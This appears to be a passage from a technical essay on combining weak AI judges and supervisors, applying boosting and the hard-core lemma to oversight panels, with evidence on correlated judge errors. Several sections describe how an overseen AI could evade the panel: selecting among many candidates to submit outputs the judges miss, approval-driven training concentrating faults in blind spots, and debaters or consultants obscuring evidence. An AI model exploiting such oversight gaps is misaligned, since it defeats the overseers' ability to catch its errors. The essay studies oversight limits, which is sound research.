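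The theorem is about classes of functions, and applying it to panels of overseers is an inference. Gopalan and colleagues present their result as being about machine learning models and circuits, and Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove a related alternative for forecasters. Other researchers have boosted weak supervisors of language models, including Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, and Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*. They use boosting as a training method and don't use the hard-core half of the correspondence.

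### Who supplies the correct verdicts

One of the two cases holds whether or not anyone knows the correct verdicts, but finding the right vote or the hard items requires knowing them. In every round, a booster compares its predictors' answers with the correct ones to decide which items need more weight, and in oversight the correct answers are often unavailable.

Agrawal and colleagues train a series of weak models on easy questions with known answers, giving more weight to the questions earlier models got wrong. The combined models then label harder questions, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Since the reweighting covers only the easy questions, it does not reveal a hard-core set among the harder ones. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that correct labels may not exist for many tasks beyond human ability.

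Weaver, a system from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), reduces the need for labels. It treats the correct answers as unknowns in a statistical model, estimates each verifier's accuracy from the pattern of their scores, and weights the verifiers accordingly. This can expose a verifier that often disagrees with more reliable ones, but not an error that they all share. If every member of a panel wrongly accepts the same 200 items, the verdicts are identical to those the panel would give if the items were acceptable and every member were right, so no method that uses only the verdicts can distinguish the two cases.

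Sending split decisions to an expert would miss these items too. Impagliazzo's algorithm gives full weight to every item the vote gets wrong, even when the vote is unanimous. Without the correct verdicts, a unanimous mistake looks the same as an easy item.

An expert could instead check a random sample. If the hard part makes up 2% of all items, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 hard ones. Those 20 may be enough to show that the panel has a problem, but they provide little material for training a new member to fix it.

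Sometimes even the experts are unreliable. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss using AI agents to research the safety of their successors. Much of this work consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. If experts can reasonably disagree about the answer, it may not even be clear what f is.

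Agnostic boosting does not solve this problem, because it only optimizes agreement with the given labels. If reviewers consistently approve a certain kind of faulty item, and those items make up 3% of the total, a panel that matches the reviewers' labels perfectly is wrong on that 3%.

### Good average accuracy is not enough

For every dense reweighting of the items, a booster needs some overseer on the panel to have an advantage of at least 5%. A panel whose members are each right on 90% of items in the original mix does not guarantee this.

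Suppose an overseer is wrong on a fraction e of items. On a measure of density d, its error is at most e/d, because no item has a weight above 1. Its advantage is therefore at least 1/2 − e/d. For e = 10%, this gives the following guarantees:

| Density of the reweighting | Guaranteed advantage |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 20% or less | none |

Using the lemma to bring the error down to 1% requires that, for every reweighting of density 2%, some overseer has an advantage on it. Average accuracy alone guarantees a 5% advantage at that density only if e is at most 0.9%, and an overseer that accurate already meets the target by itself. A panel is worth boosting only if its members differ in where they fail, which average accuracy does not measure.

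With a fixed panel, the booster can only pick the member that does best on the current reweighting. If no member beats guessing there, it needs a new overseer who does. Sang and colleagues tried to produce such overseers by training copies of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to judge whether answers to science questions were correct. The training of each new copy gave more weight to examples that earlier copies had found difficult. With AdaBoost, the first three copies scored 68.5%, 63.8% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The later copies' error was hard to reduce even on the reweighted training data, and combining the models raised accuracy only to 68.6%. With gradient boosting, a related method, accuracy fell more slowly, reaching 54.2% for the fifth copy, and the best combination scored 69.5%.

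A panel that had reached its hard-core set would behave similarly, but the experiment does not establish that these models had a hard-core set. AdaBoost may have concentrated on too few examples for the lemma to apply, and a better training method might have found a model with an advantage on the same examples.

### Verdicts with more than two options

Overseers often give grades or written comments instead of accepting or rejecting. The dichotomy between an accurate panel and a hard-core measure does not carry over directly to such verdicts, as the earlier three-label example showed. A panel that can rule out one grade on each item but has to guess among the rest can be very inaccurate even when there is no hard-core measure of the kind the two-label lemma provides.

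Agrawal and colleagues faced a similar problem in boosting models that generate text, since each step is a choice among thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). The usual extension of AdaBoost to c options gives a predictor with error e the voting weight

ln((1 − e)/e) + ln(c − 1).

With 4,000 options, the second term is 8.3. A model with 40% error then gets a weight of 8.7 and one with 50% error gets 8.3, so their votes count almost equally. Agrawal and colleagues replace the second term with one based on the error of the original pretrained model. If that error is 50%, the two weights become 0.4 and 0. Each new model now has to beat the pretrained model instead of random guessing. This makes boosting workable, but a model that fails to beat the pretrained model may still do much better than chance, so its failure does not indicate a hard-core set in the lemma's sense.

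A simpler solution is to split the task into yes/no questions. Sang and colleagues did this with their multiple-choice science questions by pairing each question with one candidate answer and asking whether that answer was correct. The lemma applies to each yes/no question separately, though a panel may then have a different hard part for each one.

### A system that chooses its own outputs

The vote's guarantee applies to a fixed mix of items. An AI system that produces the items can change the mix drastically, even if the hard part is small.

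Suppose the hard part contains 2% of the outputs that a system would ordinarily produce. The panel's vote is wrong on half of these and right on everything else, so its overall error is 1%. Now suppose the system generates k candidates for each submission and submits one from the hard part whenever it has one. The probability that a submission comes from the hard part is then 1 − 0.98ᵏ.

| Candidates per submission | Share from the hard part | Error of the vote |
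|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 35 | 51% | 25% |
| 100 | 87% | 43% |

With 100 candidates, outputs from the hard part and the panel's errors both become about 43 times as common. In general, if no item becomes more than r times as likely, a vote with error δ on the original mix has error at most rδ on the new one. At r = 1/δ this bound reaches 100%, so the original guarantee no longer limits the error.

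Training can concentrate a system's faults in the hard part even if the system can't identify that part. Suppose it produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are faulty, and 100 of the faulty ones are in the hard part. The panel rejects the other 900 faulty outputs and accepts perhaps 50 of the 100. If training then reinforces whatever the panel accepted, every fault it reinforces comes from the hard part, which originally contained only a tenth of the faults. Bowkis and colleagues argue similarly that optimising AI-generated research for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

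In the game behind Nisan's proof of the lemma, one player looks for a measure on which the circuits do badly. An overseen system under pressure to gain approval can end up in that player's role.

Noarov and Roth's Defensive Booster works even if an adversary picks each item after seeing all earlier forecasts. In each round, the algorithm announces a probability p that the answer is 1 and then learns the true answer Y, which is 0 or 1. Its forecasts are multiaccurate over the whole run, so weighting each round by |Y − p| produces a measure on which no weak predictor has much of an advantage. The density of this measure is the average of |Y − p|, which is also the expected error of someone who answers 1 with probability p. So if errors persist, the weights form a hard-core measure over the rounds that have occurred. If instead some weak predictor has an advantage on every dense reweighting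 of the rounds, the errors must eventually become rare.

For a target error of 1% and γ = 5%, this takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constants in the proof raise that to at least 640,000. A second version of the algorithm gives a similar guarantee for every stretch of consecutive rounds, so we can use it to tell when the weak predictors stopped being good enough.

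This removes the need for a fixed mix of items but makes the requirement for correct verdicts stricter, because the algorithm must receive the true answer after every round. A weather forecaster gets that feedback, but an overseer who has approved a subtly flawed safety argument may not learn of the flaw for years, if ever.

### Changing the panel's abilities

A hard-core set is hard only for a particular class of overseers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) illustrates this with seven AI judges that each judged which of two answers was better. At least one judge was wrong on 245 of 2,092 items (11.7%), and the study uses these items as one of its hard subsets. It warns that a subset selected this way favours items that these judges find difficult. It therefore adds 139 items that a language model made harder, independently of the judges' errors, by adding a minor flaw to the better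 answer and some correct statements to the worse one.

The 245 items are not necessarily a hard-core set even for the seven judges. If each judge had missed a different 35 of them, every judge would be right on 86% of the subset and a majority vote would be right on all of it. If all seven had missed the same 245, those items and another 245 that they got right would form a hard-core set of 490. The next section covers the empirical question of how often real judges err together.

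Better tools can move items out of the hard part. In another experiment by Sang and colleagues, a small language model judged answers to science questions with 67.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when a larger model supplied background knowledge for each question. The assisted judge is a different predictor, so the lemma has to be applied separately to a panel of assisted judges, which has its own best vote or its own hard part.

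Debate did not help the same small model, which scored only 66.7% after reading three rounds of it between two larger models arguing for opposite verdicts. Sang and colleagues suggest that the long, intricate arguments confused the small model, and that the debaters, which had no special training for the task, followed their instructions poorly.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts a 2018 proof by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe that polynomial-time judges cannot solve many of these problems on their own. In theory, a function could therefore be hard for every vote of unaided judges but easy for a single judge who hears a debate.

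The overseen system can also make the judges less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments on consultancy, in which a single model argues for its own answer and responds to the judge's questions. When the model argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate. In the experiments with human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An item includes the way the system presents it, so a consultant can make an easy item hard without changing the answer. In a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight, described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

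Another way to change the class is decomposition, in which overseers judge small parts of a problem and then combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues consider this useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they warn that some parts will still require judgements on which experts disagree, and that the uncertainties about the parts may be correlated. For example, ten papers may each seem to show that a model is safe, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they provide little more evidence than one.

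A dishonest debater can also exploit the decomposition by breaking a false claim into many parts so that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this by having a second AI system estimate the probability that each part is true. Its proof requires that the debater, on average over the inputs, cannot distinguish the true answers from answers drawn at random with those probabilities. This condition is closely related to multiaccuracy, which yields hard-core measures. The condition protects the judge because a debater who cannot tell which estimates are wrong has trouble exploiting them.

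### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano's reliability amplification, proposed in 2016, combines repeated calls to one agent instead of the verdicts of different overseers. Christiano wanted to build a capable system out of many decisions by a weaker agent. If each decision has a 1% chance of being bad and one bad decision ruins the result, a system that makes ten decisions fails 9.6% of the time, so the individual decisions have to become more reliable.

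In the basic version, three copies of the agent discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy independently turns bad with probability ε, at least two are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03% for ε = 1%. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random would fail in a third of these cases, or about 1% of the time overall, which is no better than using a single copy. The scheme helps to the extent that the two good copies can recognise a good proposal better than chance.

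The copies can easily recognise a good answer when the verdict is yes or no, because the two good copies agree, but they may be unable to when many answers are acceptable. If 99 of 100 equally likely answers are good but the copies cannot recognise each other's good answers, they cannot tell which of three proposals is the bad one. Christiano also assumes that the copies have similar abilities, because a much cleverer bad copy could mislead the others.

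The formula 3ε² − 2ε³ is also Schapire's bound for a vote of three predictors, but Schapire used reweighting instead of assuming independent errors. Reliability amplification does no reweighting and instead assumes that the agent has a small chance of failure on every input, so a fresh copy will probably succeed where another failed.

The obvious objection is that an agent may be likely to fail on some inputs. Here are three ways in which an agent could have an average failure rate of 1%, assuming yes/no verdicts and independent calls:

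| Where the agent fails | Vote of 3 calls | Vote of 101 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every input | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| 60% of the time on 1.67% of inputs | 1.08% | 1.6% |
| Always, on 1% of inputs | 1% | 1% |

Voting makes the results worse in the second row, because the majority is usually wrong on the difficult inputs. It makes no difference in the third row. Similarly, asking an overseer with a consistent blind spot the same question many times doesn't help.

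Christiano assigned inputs with a high chance of failure to a separate task, security amplification, which aims to make them rarer. In the lemma's terms, reliability amplification removes random errors, and security amplification has to shrink the set of hard inputs.

Christiano proposed measuring success at the second task by how difficult it is to find a bad input, rather than how often one occurs at random. This measure accounts for a system that searches for weaknesses. If the hard part contains 2% of outputs, 35 random candidates give a better than even chance of finding one of them. If it contained one in a billion, that would take about 700 million candidates, though a system with a better method than random search might need far fewer.

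Christiano's suggested method, meta-execution, divides an input among many copies of the agent so that no copy sees enough of it to trigger a failure. An attacker would then have to predict and control what the copies pass to one another. But limiting what each copy sees can also prevent the whole system from recognising an attack, and Christiano later concluded that meta-execution could not work on its own.

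## Evidence on combining weak AI judges and supervisors

The lemma implies that a panel of AI judges has an accurate weighted vote if every dense reweighting of the items leaves at least one judge with an advantage. Researchers have mostly measured simpler things, such as how often two models err together or how accurate an equal vote is. Their results show that AI judges share many mistakes, but seldom show whether the lemma's condition holds.

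### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Among 349 open models on another set of questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

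This measure doesn't directly apply to yes/no verdicts, where two wrong judges always give the same answer. The lemma depends on how often judges are wrong on the same item. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that also covers these shared errors. It subtracts the agreement expected between two independent models of the same accuracy. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

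Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama scored 51%. If an overseen system shares blind spots with its judges, its ordinary mistakes already fall in the panel's hard part, without any search for weaknesses.

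### Equal votes and their limits

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 human annotators served as the correct label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which Kohli converted into an effective number of votes:

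9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of uncorrelated judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. Ambiguous items explain only part of the shortfall from the panel's actual size, since there were still only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) also found only about two effective votes among 32 judges on three similar tasks.

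Giving each model an equal vote did little or no better than using the best single model in Kohli's experiments and in two other studies. One, *SLMJury* (2026), used small models to judge whether answers were correct. The other, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), had 15 models answer legal questions rather than judge answers.

| Panel and task | Best member | Equal vote |
|---|---|---|
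| Nine judges, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Nine judges, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Nine judges, choosing between two explanations | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Nine judges, choosing between two answers | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Best jury of three small judges | 89.55% | 89.61% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

These figures do not show that the panels have large hard-core sets. A weighted vote can put all its weight on the best member, which beats the equal vote in four of the six rows, and other weightings might do better still.

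Kohli tried three rules for weighting the judges' votes. One weighted judges by accuracy, and another estimated their reliability from their patterns of agreement. These two closed at most 11% of the gap between an equal vote and a simulated panel with independent errors. The third, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap when the judges chose between two answers, but did worse than an equal vote when they chose between explanations. Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the correlation, not the voting rule. However, Kohli did not search all possible weightings, and the effective number of votes does not limit how accurate the best one can be.

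No vote with positive weights can choose an answer that no judge gave, so the items that every judge gets wrong set a firmer limit on accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs, so no such weighting could be right on more than 94.9%. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicted far fewer. With only 16 cases, the true rate could be from about 2% to 5%.

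This limit may be much too high. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law. But 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time, and no vote could identify it.

### What the average correlation leaves out

Two panels of judges can have the same average correlation between their errors but very different prospects. Suppose each panel has 101 judges, each right on 80% of yes/no items. In the first panel, all the judges are wrong on the same 3.9% of items, and their other errors are independent. In the second, 41 judges are copies of one another, and the errors are otherwise independent.

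| | Shared blind spot | Group of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Average error correlation | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy of an equal vote | 96% | 84% |
| Accuracy of the best weighted vote | 96% | almost 100% |

The second panel does worse in an equal vote because the 41 copies dominate it. If we ignore 40 of the copies, 61 independent judges remain, and their vote is almost never wrong. No similar change helps the first panel, because its shared errors, together with an equal number of items that all its judges get right, form a hard-core set that contains 7.8% of the items.

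Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, observed a similar contrast when they added errors to real judges' verdicts. Errors shared by most judges raised the average correlation, while errors concentrated in a smaller group could lower the correlation and still make majority decisions less reliable. Neither of their two specialised methods for selecting trustworthy decisions worked best in both cases, so they recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose a method. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure selected a plain majority vote every time.

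### Judges that are right where others fail

A weak judge may be useful if it is right where stronger judges are wrong. Hossain and colleagues compared six frontier judges with five smaller open-weight models on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. On average, the frontier judges were right 89% of the time and the open-weight ones 66%. The average error correlation was 0.44 between two frontier judges and 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one.

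We estimate from these figures that when one frontier judge is wrong, another is right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. An open-weight judge, though weaker overall, is right about 57% of the time on the same items.

An equal vote uses that advantage poorly. All 11 judges together reached 91.5%, while three of the frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, reached 93.3% together without the other eight. The best weighting of all 11 must reach at least 93.3%, because it can give the other eight zero weight.

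Li and colleagues also found that weaker judges can improve a panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This raised the accuracy of the vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on each of four datasets. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

Wrong labels could explain part of the correlation between strong judges' errors. Suppose two judges err independently on 5% of items, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Each judge then disagrees with the labels on 7.7% of items, and the judges' apparent errors have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But their judges were open-weight models with an average accuracy of about 63%. For judges who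 are right more than 90% of the time, the same number of wrong labels would make up a much larger share of the apparent errors.

### Weighted verifiers

The best evidence that weighting can help a great deal comes from Weaver, the system that estimates verifiers' accuracies from the pattern of their scores. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers scored all of them. The verifiers were language models acting as judges and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Weaver then selected one answer per question. The results are averages over four benchmarks of mathematics and exam questions:

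| Method of selection | Correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| First answer written | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Equal average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver's success resembles the lemma's first case, in which a good weighted vote exists. But selecting one answer out of 100 is easier than judging every answer correctly, because a combined score can be wrong about many of them and still rank a correct one first. The 87.7% measures selection accuracy, not the accuracy of a yes/no vote on each answer, so it cannot rule out a hard-core set among the individual answers.

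The research team also found that weights learned from the correct answers improved selection by up to 11.2 percentage points over equal averages. With labels for only 1% of the data, the accuracy of the learned weights fell by about 20% on average. Weaver avoids this loss by relying mainly on unlabelled scores. Its statistical model assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether an answer is correct. Real verifiers break this assumption, and the gains from adding more of them levelled off, which the team attributes to shared biases on hard examples.

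### Boosted supervisors

Supervisors can also provide training labels. In OpenAI's 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, a larger model trained on a small model's labels could become more accurate than its supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes later attempts to filter the weak labels, train a chain of models and combine several supervisors.

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although their supervisors averaged 79.2%. Training on true labels raised it to 86.3%. Students gained more when their mistakes differed more from their supervisor's.

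To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues looked at test items that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right. Students trained on the supervisor's labels got 71.9% of these right. Items that are hard for a supervisor therefore need not be hard for its student, even though the student's training labels include the supervisor's mistakes.

Agrawal and colleagues' system, EnsemW2S, boosts up to five supervisors before they label data for the student. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B models as supervisors and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The first two datasets below contain science questions, and the third contains mathematics questions.

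| | ARC | Quartz | Math-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 54.0% | 81.3% | 61.7% |
| Five supervisors with equal weights | 52.8% | 76.0% | 56.3% |
| Boosted supervisors | 57.0% | 85.2% | 64.0% |
| Student of one supervisor | 56.7% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
| Student of boosted supervisors | 58.7% | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| Student trained on true labels | 59.4% | 88.8% | 65.9% |

On all three datasets, five supervisors with equal weights did worse than one, while the boosted ensemble did better. The comparison gives boosting a slight advantage, because Agrawal and colleagues used validation data to choose how many boosted models to combine.

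Boosting helped little when the supervisors were barely better than guessing, as the theory predicts for cases where the weak-learning assumption fails. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters answered 50.2% of the Quartz questions correctly, where guessing gives about 50%, and the boosted ensemble reached only 50.6%.

The closest match to the theorem is a smaller experiment that applied ordinary AdaBoost to GPT-2 models on yes/no science questions. Accuracy improved by 6.5% on average when the training and test questions were similar, and by 3% when the supervisors learned from easy questions and were tested on hard ones. Sang and colleagues had gained almost nothing from AdaBoost on a similar task, so the result seems to depend on the models and the training method.

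These experiments resemble the lemma's first case when boosting helps and its second case when boosting stalls, but they do not establish either one. Five rounds are far fewer than the roughly 540 votes needed to reach an error of 1%, even with independent predictors that have an advantage of 5%. A stalled run also does not identify a hard-core set, because AdaBoost is not a smooth booster.

### A direct test

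A smooth booster could test the condition directly. The experimenter needs yes/no items with trustworthy labels and every judge's verdict on each item, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a target error δ and an advantage γ, and give all items equal weight.
2. Find the judge with the largest advantage on the current weights. If it is no larger than γ, stop: the weights form a hard-core measure for this panel.
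3. Otherwise, give that judge one more vote and reweight the items with the update-and-projection booster, which keeps the density at δ.
4. If the error of the vote is now at most δ, stop: the panel has a good weighted vote. Otherwise, return to step 2.

For δ = 1% and γ = 5%, this takes at most 3,685 rounds, but each judge examines each item only once because later rounds reuse those verdicts. The experimenter should then repeat the final measurement on new labelled items, computing the new items' weights from the recorded votes and adjustments, because the first result might reflect chance patterns in the original sample.

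The test needs a lot of data. With 1,000 items and δ = 10%, the final weights may add up to only 100 items. A judge's measured accuracy on 100 items has a standard error of five percentage points, so we could not reliably distinguish an advantage of 5% from none. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 25,000 items, or 250,000 if δ is 1%.

Wrong labels are another problem, because the booster gives more weight to items where accurate judges disagree with the label. Experts would have to recheck the labels of the most heavily weighted items before anyone could conclude that these items are hard.

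No published study appears to have run this test on AI judges. The closest theoretical work is by Noarov and Roth, who define the smooth weak-learning condition for a finite set of labelled cases, so their definition would apply to a benchmark of judges' verdicts.

With three judges, a vote with positive weights either follows the majority or copies one judge, so published accuracy figures are enough to bound how accurate such a vote can be. On the 400 RewardBench pairs, the majority of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3%, while the individual judges were right on 91% to 93%. No positive weighting of these three can therefore do better than about 93.3%, which leaves 27 errors. Negative weights and shifted thresholds would not help either, provided that the better answer comes first as often as second. By the equality between hinge loss and density, some reweighting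 of the pairs with a total weight of at least 54 leaves none of the three judges with any advantage.

The same reasoning does not work for a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, in which judges also compare pairs of answers. The three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time, so at least one judge was more accurate than the vote.

The next step on the RewardBench pairs would be to measure the accuracy of the five open-weight judges on the reweighted items. Their estimated accuracy of 57% is an average over items that one frontier judge gets wrong. It could be closer to 50% on items that all three frontier judges get wrong, in which case adding the open-weight judges would not remove the hard part.
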